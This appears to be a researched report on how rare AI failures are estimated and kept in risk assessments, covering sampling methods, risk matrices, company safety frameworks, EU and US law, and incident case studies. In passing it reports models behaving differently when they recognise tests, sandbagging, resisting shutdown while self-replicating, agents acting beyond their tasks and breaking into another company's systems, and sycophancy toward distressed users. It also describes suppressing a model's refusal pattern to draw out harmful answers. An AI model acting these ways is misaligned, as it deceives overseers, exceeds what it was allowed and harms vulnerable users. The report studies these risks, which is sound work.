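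The researchers also tried the method on behaviour that no user had asked for. A model wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as those that make a chatbot act as a sales or medical assistant. The researchers then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding being switched off or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no set of instructions in the small test had made the bad choice the more likely one. A model that chooses a bad option in a questionnaire may not take that action in practice.

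### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Extrapolation needs a query-level probability for each test input, and these are expensive to measure by asking again and again. If a letter changes the dose once in 10,000 tries, 500 tries have only a 5 percent chance of showing it even once. *Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. For k answers x₁ to xₖ from the altered model, the estimate is:

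p ≈ (1/k) × Σ [original(xᵢ) / altered(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here original(xᵢ) and altered(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and altered models write the answer xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The ratio original(xᵢ)/altered(xᵢ) is the answer's weight. If the altered model is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

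The vendor might use an altered version of the dosing assistant to generate 500 answers to one letter. Suppose, for simplicity, that only three harmful answers are possible.

| Harmful answer | Chance in the original | Chance in the altered model | Weight | Expected number in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra zero | 2 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Grams for milligrams | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0001 | 50 |
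| Daily instead of weekly | 10 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005 |

The 150 answers in the top two rows add up to 150 × 0.0001 / 500, or 3 in 100,000, which is correct for those two errors. But the alteration made the third error rarer, so the 500 answers will almost certainly not include it. The vendor would then report 3 in 100,000 when the true figure is 13 in 100,000. If the third error did appear once, its weight of 10 would raise the estimate to about 2 percent, about 150 times the true figure. The method is correct on average only because these very rare overestimates balance the usual underestimate. A good alteration must therefore make every kind of harmful answer more common, by a similar factor.

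Angell and colleagues altered their models without retraining them. As a model processes text, its layers produce lists of numbers. They averaged these lists separately for harmful and harmless requests, and used the difference between the averages to find a pattern linked to refusing. Partly removing this pattern while the model runs makes the model refuse less. To keep the altered model close to the original, they could blend the two models' probabilities for each token, or have the altered model write the first few tokens and the original write the rest. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

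The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Estimating a probability of around 1 in 10,000 took 500 answers. However, the comparison used 10,000 plain samples per request, which is too few to confirm probabilities much lower than 1 in 10,000. Some of the reported estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked them.

An estimate that is accurate for one wording of a request can also be wrong for another. A separate model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28 percent with the most harmful rewording. So if the vendor finds that one hidden instruction almost never works, it should test many other wordings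 of that instruction before calling the assistant safe.

The hospitals could not do this themselves if they could only access the assistant through the vendor, because the method requires the model's internal numbers. The experiments used single questions to models that do not write out their reasoning first. An agent that works for hours could fail in many more ways, and an alteration might miss some of them.

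### Rarer failures, closed models and proven bounds

Angell and colleagues altered the model using examples of the unwanted behaviour, which are hard to get if it almost never happens. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model without such examples. They choose a signal that should rise as the failure gets closer. For an agent that might wrongly delete a database, it could be the probability that the next command is "delete". They adjust a copy of the model in small steps to raise the signal, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. They strengthen the penalty when the weights start to vary too much, which is a sign that the copy favours some routes to the failure over others.

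For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. The events were mostly stand-ins, such as a chosen token appearing anywhere in a short text. Yang and colleagues chose them because they could calculate the true probability separately, from the chance the model gives that token at every step. Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 10 percent by plain sampling would take around 100 billion texts. Their results are therefore better verified than earlier ones, but they come from models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, much smaller than those used for serious work. The warning signal also cannot detect a route to failure that the altered model never takes, like the "daily instead of weekly" error in the table.

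Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's answers, so a customer could use their method on a closed product. It climbs towards a rare outcome in stages. In one test they looked for prompts that make Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce at least 20,000 tokens. They started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest outputs, which all ran to at least 878 tokens. They made small changes to these prompts to get a new set that also passed 878, and again kept the longest tenth. The next two cut-offs were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, about a third of the outputs reached 20,000. The estimate is the product of the shares:

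0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such output, too few for a useful estimate.

The method works only if testers can rank answers by how close they come to disaster. The hospitals could use it for overdoses, moving from doses 30 percent too high to twice and then ten times the correct dose. It would be less useful for an instruction that the assistant either obeys or ignores, with nothing in between. Eshra and colleagues tested only very long and very repetitive outputs. Their prompts were strings of tokens that a small model helped to generate from random numbers, and using a different small model changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100. They present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

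All these methods give estimates, which can be too high or too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful answer. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch is a choice of token with a known probability. A program follows the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Any harmful answers it misses could only increase the total.

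Researchers proved that a small Llama model, when asked about the best ways to rob a bank, would give a harmful answer at least 1.3 times in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same computing budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 10 percent. The true rate could therefore be anywhere between about one in a million and one in ten. A proven lower limit can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe, because a low limit may only mean that the search did not go far enough.

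The guarantee also depends on a reliable judge of harm and on the assumption that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. That assumption would fail if an assistant wrote a wrong dose and corrected it in the next sentence.

### Searching for failures that nobody has named

Every method so far needs someone to specify the behaviour, whether as a sentence, a threshold or instructions to a judge. A vendor that has never thought of instructions hidden in letters will not measure how often they work. The vendor can use Li, Hays and colleagues' statistical bound on unseen types of failure to learn how likely a new type is, but not what it would be.

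*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for failures in AI agents. It builds new test tasks from existing ones, such as editing code or handling a customer's request, and checks that a correct solution passes each new task and that doing nothing fails it. When an agent fails a task, a language model reads the record of what the agent did and proposes a cause.

The system then tests that explanation. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet but never saves the report. The task may have been too hard, or the agent may have a habit of stopping once it has the answer. The system writes new tasks with different data that also require the agent to save a file. If the same error recurs in at least two thirds of them, with a minimum of three tasks, the system treats it as a habit of the agent. Finally, it groups failures with the same cause and describes each group.

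Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of models and agent software, and produced 536 descriptions. Reviewers accepted 90 percent of the descriptions and correctly rejected 83 percent of similar but wrong ones. In one group of failures, agents passed a customer to a human colleague and then skipped the steps needed to close the case. The hospitals might not have thought of this failure, but it could matter to them if the assistant referred a difficult case to a pharmacist and left the old order active.

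The system is good at finding failures that nobody has named, but not at finding rare ones. It runs each task three times, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs of a task has a 0.03 percent chance of appearing. It also studies only runs in which the agent failed the task. An agent that saved the report but also sent patients' records to a stranger would pass, unless the task's checker looked for that. Most of the failures the system finds are ordinary incomplete work.

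But unnamed failures are not always rare. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, agents took unauthorised action in about one run in twelve, so a few dozen runs would very probably reveal a case if somebody checked what the agents did outside their task.

Other tools search less widely. Anthropic's Bloom writes its own test scenarios, but Eshra and colleagues describe it as measuring how often and how severely a model shows behaviours the tester has specified. It can reveal unexpected situations in which those behaviours occur, but not unexpected kinds of behaviour. Some testers instead search for the exact wording that makes a model fail. Jones and colleagues point out that this can find inputs too strange for any user to type, and can miss failures that ordinary inputs would cause.

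A vendor could use an open-ended search to find a new failure, then use importance sampling to measure how often it happens. For the order that stays active, the search would produce a description of the failure, and the vendor could then write a rule that detects two active orders for the same drug. None of these papers tested this combination on a severe harm.

### When tests differ from real use

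A forecast from 1,000 letters to 100,000 assumes that both sets come from the same source. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets from the same pool of machine-written requests, and the larger set was at most a thousand times the size of the smaller one. They did not study what happens when the inputs change. Attackers are especially likely to change their letters, because they can see which ones fail and write better ones. A trend fitted to last year's letters is then little use for predicting how a system will handle the new ones.

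OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic with Deployment Simulation, a method that estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those of real users. According to Eshra and colleagues, its estimates become less precise as the behaviour gets rarer. A vendor may therefore have to choose between realistic conversations in which the failure rarely appears and artificial ones in which it appears more often.

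The vendor can also keep measuring after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest query-level probability among real inputs as an early warning. If the riskiest letter in January had a 1 in a million chance of changing a dose and the riskiest in June had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the vendor could act before any patient received a wrong dose. The vendor would still have to know which behaviour to look for.

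A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models are increasingly able to tell the two apart. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100 cases when it treats the situation as real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, the measured rate will be 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too low. Importance sampling cannot correct this, because its weights convert the altered model's answers into an estimate of the original model's behaviour on the same prompt. If the original model recognises that prompt as a test, the result is a precise estimate of its behaviour in tests rather than in real use.

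## What decides whether a rare outcome, once named, stays in the assessment?

The hospitals' risk register now has dozens of entries, but the team has money for only a few controls, so it has to rank the entries. At this stage it can still drop a rare outcome it has already identified, because a common way of ranking risks favours frequent, moderate losses over rare, severe ones. Company policies and laws also set conditions for which outcomes count.

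### How a risk matrix can hide a catastrophe

Many teams use a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. They score each risk from 1 to 5 on each scale and multiply the two scores. Risks with a low product get less attention or come off the list.

Suppose risk A is that the pharmacy software goes down for a day, and risk B is that a faulty update corrupts the assistant's doses in every hospital overnight.

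| | Yearly probability | Loss | Matrix score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.3 | £10,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 | £3,000 |
| Risk B | 0.001 | £10 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | £10,000 |

The matrix ranks A first, although B's expected annual loss is more than three times as large. The error comes from multiplying scores as if they were amounts. A is 300 times as likely as B, but its probability score is only 4 times as high. B's loss is 1,000 times as large as A's, but its loss score is only 2.5 times as high. The scores therefore shrink the difference in loss much more than the difference in probability.

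The bands at the ends of the scales make this worse. If the lowest band covers every probability below 1 percent a year, no outcome in that band can score more than 5 out of 25, however many people it would kill. If B's loss were £1 billion, its expected yearly loss would be £1 million but its score would still be 5, so a team that discusses only entries scoring 6 or more would never discuss it.

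In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, and that this is most likely when the severe risks are also the improbable ones. He argued that a matrix can then be worse than useless. This matrix always ranks A and B in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would rank them correctly half the time.

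The team can easily fix part of the problem by making each step on both scales stand for a factor of ten and adding the scores instead of multiplying them. A probability above 10 percent might score 5, and one between 0.1 and 1 percent might score 3. With the same loss scores as before, A then has 5 + 2 = 7 points and B has 3 + 5 = 8. Rounding still causes errors, because two risks in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss.

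Better arithmetic doesn't help, though, if the probability estimate is poor. If the chance of the faulty update could be anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 a year, its expected annual loss is between £100,000 and £100. Risk A, at £3,000, could rank above or below it.

Matrices remain popular because they are quick to use and don't require precise figures. They also satisfy some rules. For example, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lets a developer express a risk as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

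### Judging severity first

Chemical engineers face the same difficulty when they review a plant for possible accidents. An article from the American chemical engineers' professional body, AIChE (2024), argues that a team should settle how bad an outcome could be before discussing how often it might happen. Engineers can calculate how far an explosion would reach, but they can't be sure how likely it is. In this field, severity means the worst credible harm if no safeguard works.

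The hospitals' team could adopt a simple rule that any outcome that could kill a patient if every control failed stays on the register, whatever its probability. The hidden instruction in a referral letter would stay, because without the doctor and the alarm nothing would stop the overdose. The team would then spend its time on how reliable those controls are, which it can investigate, instead of arguing about how many people might want to poison a patient.

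The main drawback of keeping every outcome that could kill somebody is the extra work. If 40 of 60 entries meet that test and each needs two hours of analysis, the team has 80 hours of work before it can rank anything. The problem is greater for the developer of a general-purpose model, because a great many uses could lead to a death if there were no safeguards. The developer has to set a higher severity threshold, and somebody then has to justify it.

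Severity can also be hard to judge, as the Castle Bravo test showed. The developer of an AI model, for example, may not know how many hospitals will install it. The word "credible" is another weakness, because a chair who finds the hidden instruction implausible can still delete the entry on the grounds that it isn't credible.

Another option is to list catastrophic outcomes separately, so that they aren't ranked against broken servers. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) offer material for such a list in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, which they wrote to supplement the voluntary framework of NIST, the American standards agency. They took an existing government scale for rating impacts and added factors that could make the consequences for society severe or catastrophic. One of their concerns is that many important services could rely on the same model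 and fail together, as in risk B. They also point out that harms to individuals can add up to a catastrophe, which a team could miss if it rated the drifting dose one patient at a time.

A separate list needs its own budget and someone responsible for it, or nobody will open it. It also does not settle the hardest question, which is how to divide spending between it and the ordinary list.

The easiest remedy is to write down why the team removed an entry. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI companies from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a commitment to publish the risks the company considered and its reasons for including or excluding them. For the hidden instruction, the hospitals' record might read, "We removed this entry in March because we assume that only clerks can add letters to a record. We will reopen it if patients can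 upload documents." When the hospitals launch a patient app that allows uploads the following year, someone can see that the reason no longer holds.

Recording the reasons for dropping an outcome takes a few minutes per entry, but the record helps only if somebody checks it when the system changes. Publishing the reasons could show attackers which scenarios a company has decided not to defend against, so the company may have to keep some reasons private.

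### What OpenAI's five criteria filter out

The largest AI companies already keep separate lists of catastrophic risks, in documents they call safety frameworks. Whether a rare outcome stays in the assessment then depends on how risks get onto these lists. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gives its closest attention to "Tracked Categories", and a capability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria.

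| Criterion | What it requires | What it can remove | The case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm | A harm whose mechanism nobody understands yet | It keeps out idle speculation |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm | A harm that depends on how a customer connects the model to other software | A limit that nobody can measure can't trigger a response |
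| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An overdose that kills 200 people | Smaller harms could crowd out the largest |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the outcome at that scale or cost, or with so little skill, using the tools of 2021 | A harm that was already as easy to cause without advanced AI | It directs effort to what AI adds |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Slow damage that society could still correct | Slow harms leave time to respond after release |

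Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI tests for these and defines two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

None of the criteria excludes an outcome just because it has never happened, and "net new" favours harms that were impossible or much harder to cause before. OpenAI describes its Critical threshold as a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent" and acknowledges that safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never occurred. The framework therefore leaves more room for unprecedented outcomes than the hospitals' chair did.

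"Measurable" is harder to defend as a condition for staying on the list. Being unable to measure a danger doesn't make it smaller, though requiring a measurement before setting a threshold is reasonable. The last criterion also depends on someone noticing a slow harm in time. Incident archives are least likely to record slow harms, so the time to respond could pass before anyone knows the harm has started.

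A risk that fails a criterion may still be studied. OpenAI has five "Research Categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet qualify for tracking. They include a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, to copy itself while resisting shutdown, and to *sandbag*, which means performing differently in a safety test than in real use. OpenAI commits to studying these risks and developing ways to measure them. The categories have no High and Critical thresholds of their own, but some already affect decisions. If a model can sandbag, for example, testers must find a way around it or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

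The 2025 revision moved long-range autonomy and self-replication into this group because OpenAI considered the accounts of how they could cause harm too immature. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, strongly disagreed, arguing that autonomy was advancing quickly and that a new benchmark showed models getting close to replicating themselves. How a risk is treated therefore depends heavily on who judges whether it is mature.

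The same revision removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Regulation has since brought the subject back. The EU code requires developers to always assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI publishes a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it follows that code. A company can therefore drop a risk from its own framework and still have to assess it for regulators.

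OpenAI's criteria may soon change. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company said it was rewriting the framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), but it apparently had not published the new version by mid-November. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, each document would be a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that a risk is acceptable. By November, a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

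A safety case could be better than a list of categories at keeping rare outcomes in the assessment, because its writers have to argue that the whole activity is safe. But they can still leave out a danger that nobody has named, and a reviewer may not notice the omission.

### How companies scored on finding unknown risks

Filtering applies only to risks that somebody has proposed, so it also matters whether companies look for new ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on familiar categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and did not define a process for detecting new threats.

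| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For identifying risks, that score is less than half the available marks, so companies could not reach a high standard just by imitating one another. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. These totals also cover matters such as security and board oversight, so they don't show which company is best at looking for unknown risks.

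The graders work at SaferAI, or did during the study. SaferAI promotes AI risk management, and the graders based their criteria on an earlier proposal whose lead author was one of them. A company with a different view of good practice could reasonably dispute some scores. The graders also assessed companies' written commitments, not their practice. A company might search widely for new dangers without promising to, or promise a search and do it badly. The near-zero scores therefore show that the public can't hold most of these companies to a search, though the companies may still carry one out.

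OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed a process for identifying unknown risks, according to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The 2025 version describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research, outside experts and government, with periodic reviews of its risk categories.

In November 2026, after the grading, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, partly so that they could find failures it had not anticipated. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. This is closer to searching for unknown risks than another test in a familiar category would be, but it covers only one part of OpenAI's work.

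### What NIST and the EU code ask for

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is voluntary guidance for American companies and the central part of a framework that the agency is now revising. Under it, an organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of every impact it has identified. The suggested evidence includes past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Most of this concerns past events, so evidence for an unprecedented outcome has to fall under the category of "other data".

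NIST also asks organisations to start by measuring the most significant risks and to document any that they will not or cannot measure. This is a better rule for rare outcomes than OpenAI's "measurable" criterion, because an outcome with no test stays in the record. Barrett and colleagues take the same view in their guidance, which requires a practice to be "measurable or at least documentable".

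Although NIST's framework is voluntary, Barrett and colleagues suggest that insurers and courts may treat its use as a sign of reasonable care. But the guidance does not specify how long an unlikely risk should stay on a list, so a company could document the hidden instruction once, rate it "very unlikely" and never review it again.

The EU code requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to always include four risks in their risk assessments: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer can't remove any of these, even if it seems improbable.

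Measure 2.1 of the code also requires a wider search, in which the developer first lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must consider serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, and information from regulators and researchers. It then examines each risk's characteristics and possible sources, such as the model's abilities, its tendencies and the tools it can use. Finally, it decides which risks are *systemic*. Under Measure 2.2, it must write scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified.

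This final decision can also exclude a rare outcome, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The drifting dose would probably fail the first condition, since any model that rounded up could cause it. The code treats speed and irreversibility more flexibly than OpenAI's framework. Both count towards a risk being systemic, but a slow or reversible harm can still qualify.

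A developer can also keep a risk that it doesn't know how to measure. It must define measurable levels for the four named risks, but may use a different standard for other risks if measurable levels are unsuitable. The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which could reveal risks not yet on the list.

The developer still makes most of these choices, including how many scenarios are "appropriate" and whether an extra risk is systemic. It must record its key decisions and show the records to the EU's AI Office on request, but the public may see little. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers only have to publish summaries under limited conditions.

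Developers must obey the EU's AI Act, but signing the code is voluntary. A developer that follows the code is presumed to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support in July 2025, while Meta said it would not sign, so it must show compliance another way. The legal duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models a year later.

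An official can easily check whether a developer assessed cyberattacks, but spotting a missing risk requires someone who has thought of it independently. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting warned that the AI Office lacked people to follow developments at the frontier, and that this was "nobody's job". They called for a dedicated foresight unit and many more staff.

### California and New York

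California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that also covers the models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The law should make companies more careful about keeping their promises, but it could discourage them from promising to look for risks they do not yet know how to handle.

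The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
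- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's numerical threshold is far lower than OpenAI's. An attack that killed 500 people would count in California but fall short of the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework. But California's conditions on how the harm happens are narrower. If the drifting dose injured 300 patients over a year, that would be six times California's minimum, but it wouldn't qualify because it isn't a single incident and the assistant has done none of the three things on the list.

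Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a catastrophe that has happened, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards. Reports of such deception can alert the state to a near miss before anyone gets hurt.

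New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

### Does "reasonably foreseeable" cover outcomes without precedent?

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, and California's definition also requires a risk to be foreseeable. If foreseeable meant "has happened before", these laws would exclude every unprecedented outcome.

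Under the EU code, an outcome does not seem to need a precedent to stay in the assessment. The code requires every developer to assess the risk of loss of control, although nobody has recorded a catastrophe of that kind. Its preamble also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and says that developers should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks.

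Older negligence cases suggest where the limit might lie, though they don't decide what these AI laws mean. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), an asbestos cement cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted and burned a worker. Nobody had known the cover could react that way, and the Court of Appeal decided that his employer was not liable.

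Aven's three kinds of surprise help apply the distinction. An event that nobody could have known about, like the reaction in the vat, is probably not foreseeable. An event that somebody knew about but the assessors did not may well be foreseeable, if a reasonable search would have found it. The drifting dose is an example, since a hazard analysis could reveal it. An event that the assessors considered but dismissed as too improbable has already been foreseen, so the dispute would be about whether they had good reason to dismiss it.

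AI has no settled standard for a reasonable search. It could mean checking an incident archive, or it could mean hazard analysis, a varied panel of experts and weeks of open-ended testing. Courts may soon have to consider such questions. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

The legal standard also affects whether people keep good records. A cautious lawyer might advise the team not to write down that it considered a hidden instruction and removed it from the register, because the note would prove that the hospitals had foreseen the attack. But a court applying this standard would ask what a reasonable team would have anticipated, and an empty register would not show that the attack was unforeseeable. With the note, the hospitals can at least show that they had a reason for the removal, and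 the next team can check whether that reason still holds.

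## Would these methods have caught the severe AI harms that surprised assessors?

Anyone who asks whether a better risk assessment would have caught a past accident has an advantage over the original assessors, because they already know what happened. Still, three AI failures that surprised the companies responsible are documented well enough to attempt an answer. In 2023, a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian. In 2025, ChatGPT became too agreeable at a time when many people were turning to it in distress. In 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

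### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, once you know that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent.

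The bias also affects which evidence looks important. After an accident, investigators search for warnings about that one outcome, but beforehand those warnings were mixed in with many others about things that never happened.

A fairer test of a method is whether its standard questions lead to the right answer when nobody knows the outcome, and how many other entries they would produce. Showing that the method *could* have led to the right answer isn't enough. The number of entries matters because a team with 400 on its register might have had the right one and done nothing about it.

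### The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a car driven by a person hit her and threw her into the next lane. A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, braked too late, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her 20 feet.

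Cruise (2024) published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the taxi's software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout.

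The documents do not show what Cruise had assessed beforehand, because Quinn Emanuel left the company's safety processes out of its review. The software chose between pulling over and an emergency stop, so someone had presumably considered that driving on after some collisions would be dangerous. But they seem to have missed the case where the software chooses wrongly and a person is under the car.

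*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a separate analysis of the same documents by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, recounts that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian in such a crash, and that the chief executive called the event an "edge case". These remarks don't show that Cruise had thought of the outcome and dismissed it as improbable, because they were made after the crash, and the staff were talking about how the woman landed in front of the taxi, not about what the taxi did next. They do suggest how colleagues might have answered an engineer who raised the scenario. On the published evidence, the most likely explanation is that nobody imagined it.

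STPA could plausibly have identified the danger of the car pulling over with someone underneath it. The team has to ask when the command to pull over would be unsafe, and "when someone is under the car" is not hard to think of. The team then asks why the software might give the command anyway, and STPA looks for causes such as the software misinterpreting the collision. A search for broken parts would have been less useful, since Exponent identified no hardware or software failure.

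STPA would also have described the danger in a way that is harder to dismiss. It is very unlikely that another car will throw a pedestrian in front of the taxi, but "the taxi moves while someone is underneath" covers that case as well as a cyclist who falls and a child who runs out from behind a van.

Some of this is still hindsight. A full analysis of a driverless car would contain many commands, and the team might have worried more about taxis that failed to pull over. Cruise's cars had blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have encouraged the company to make them clear the road quickly. A team that spotted the danger of pulling over would have had to weigh it against blocked streets. One possible compromise was a short wait before moving again, since remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the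 impact, by which time it was already moving.

Exponent compared the car with human drivers and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided hitting the woman, but that an alert driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. The collision was hard to foresee. The dragging required only that a car hit somebody and then move, so it is much fairer to expect an assessment to include the dragging.

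California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, a further consequence that had little to do with software. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed state and federal regulators the next day, but nobody pointed it out in the early meetings. Cruise had planned to show a video instead of describing the dragging, and the connection kept failing. Koopman thinks the poor disclosure was arguably a bigger reason for the shutdown than the crash. A premortem that began "we have lost our permit" might have led someone to ask who would tell the regulator bad news.

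### ChatGPT and people in distress

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT much more *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company checked before releasing a model update. It had tested the model's skills and its answers to questions about suicide and health, although the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. A small group of users had tried the update and liked it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's rules for the model discouraged it. But no release test measured sycophancy, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it, though some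 of them said the model felt slightly off.

In this case people had raised the problem, and there is no sign that anybody dismissed it as improbable. It was missed because it was discussed but never tested for. More testing of the same kind would not have helped, because the model's fault was that it pleased users too much, and a larger trial would only have given stronger evidence that they liked it.

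In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The table converts these estimates into numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users that Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
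|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

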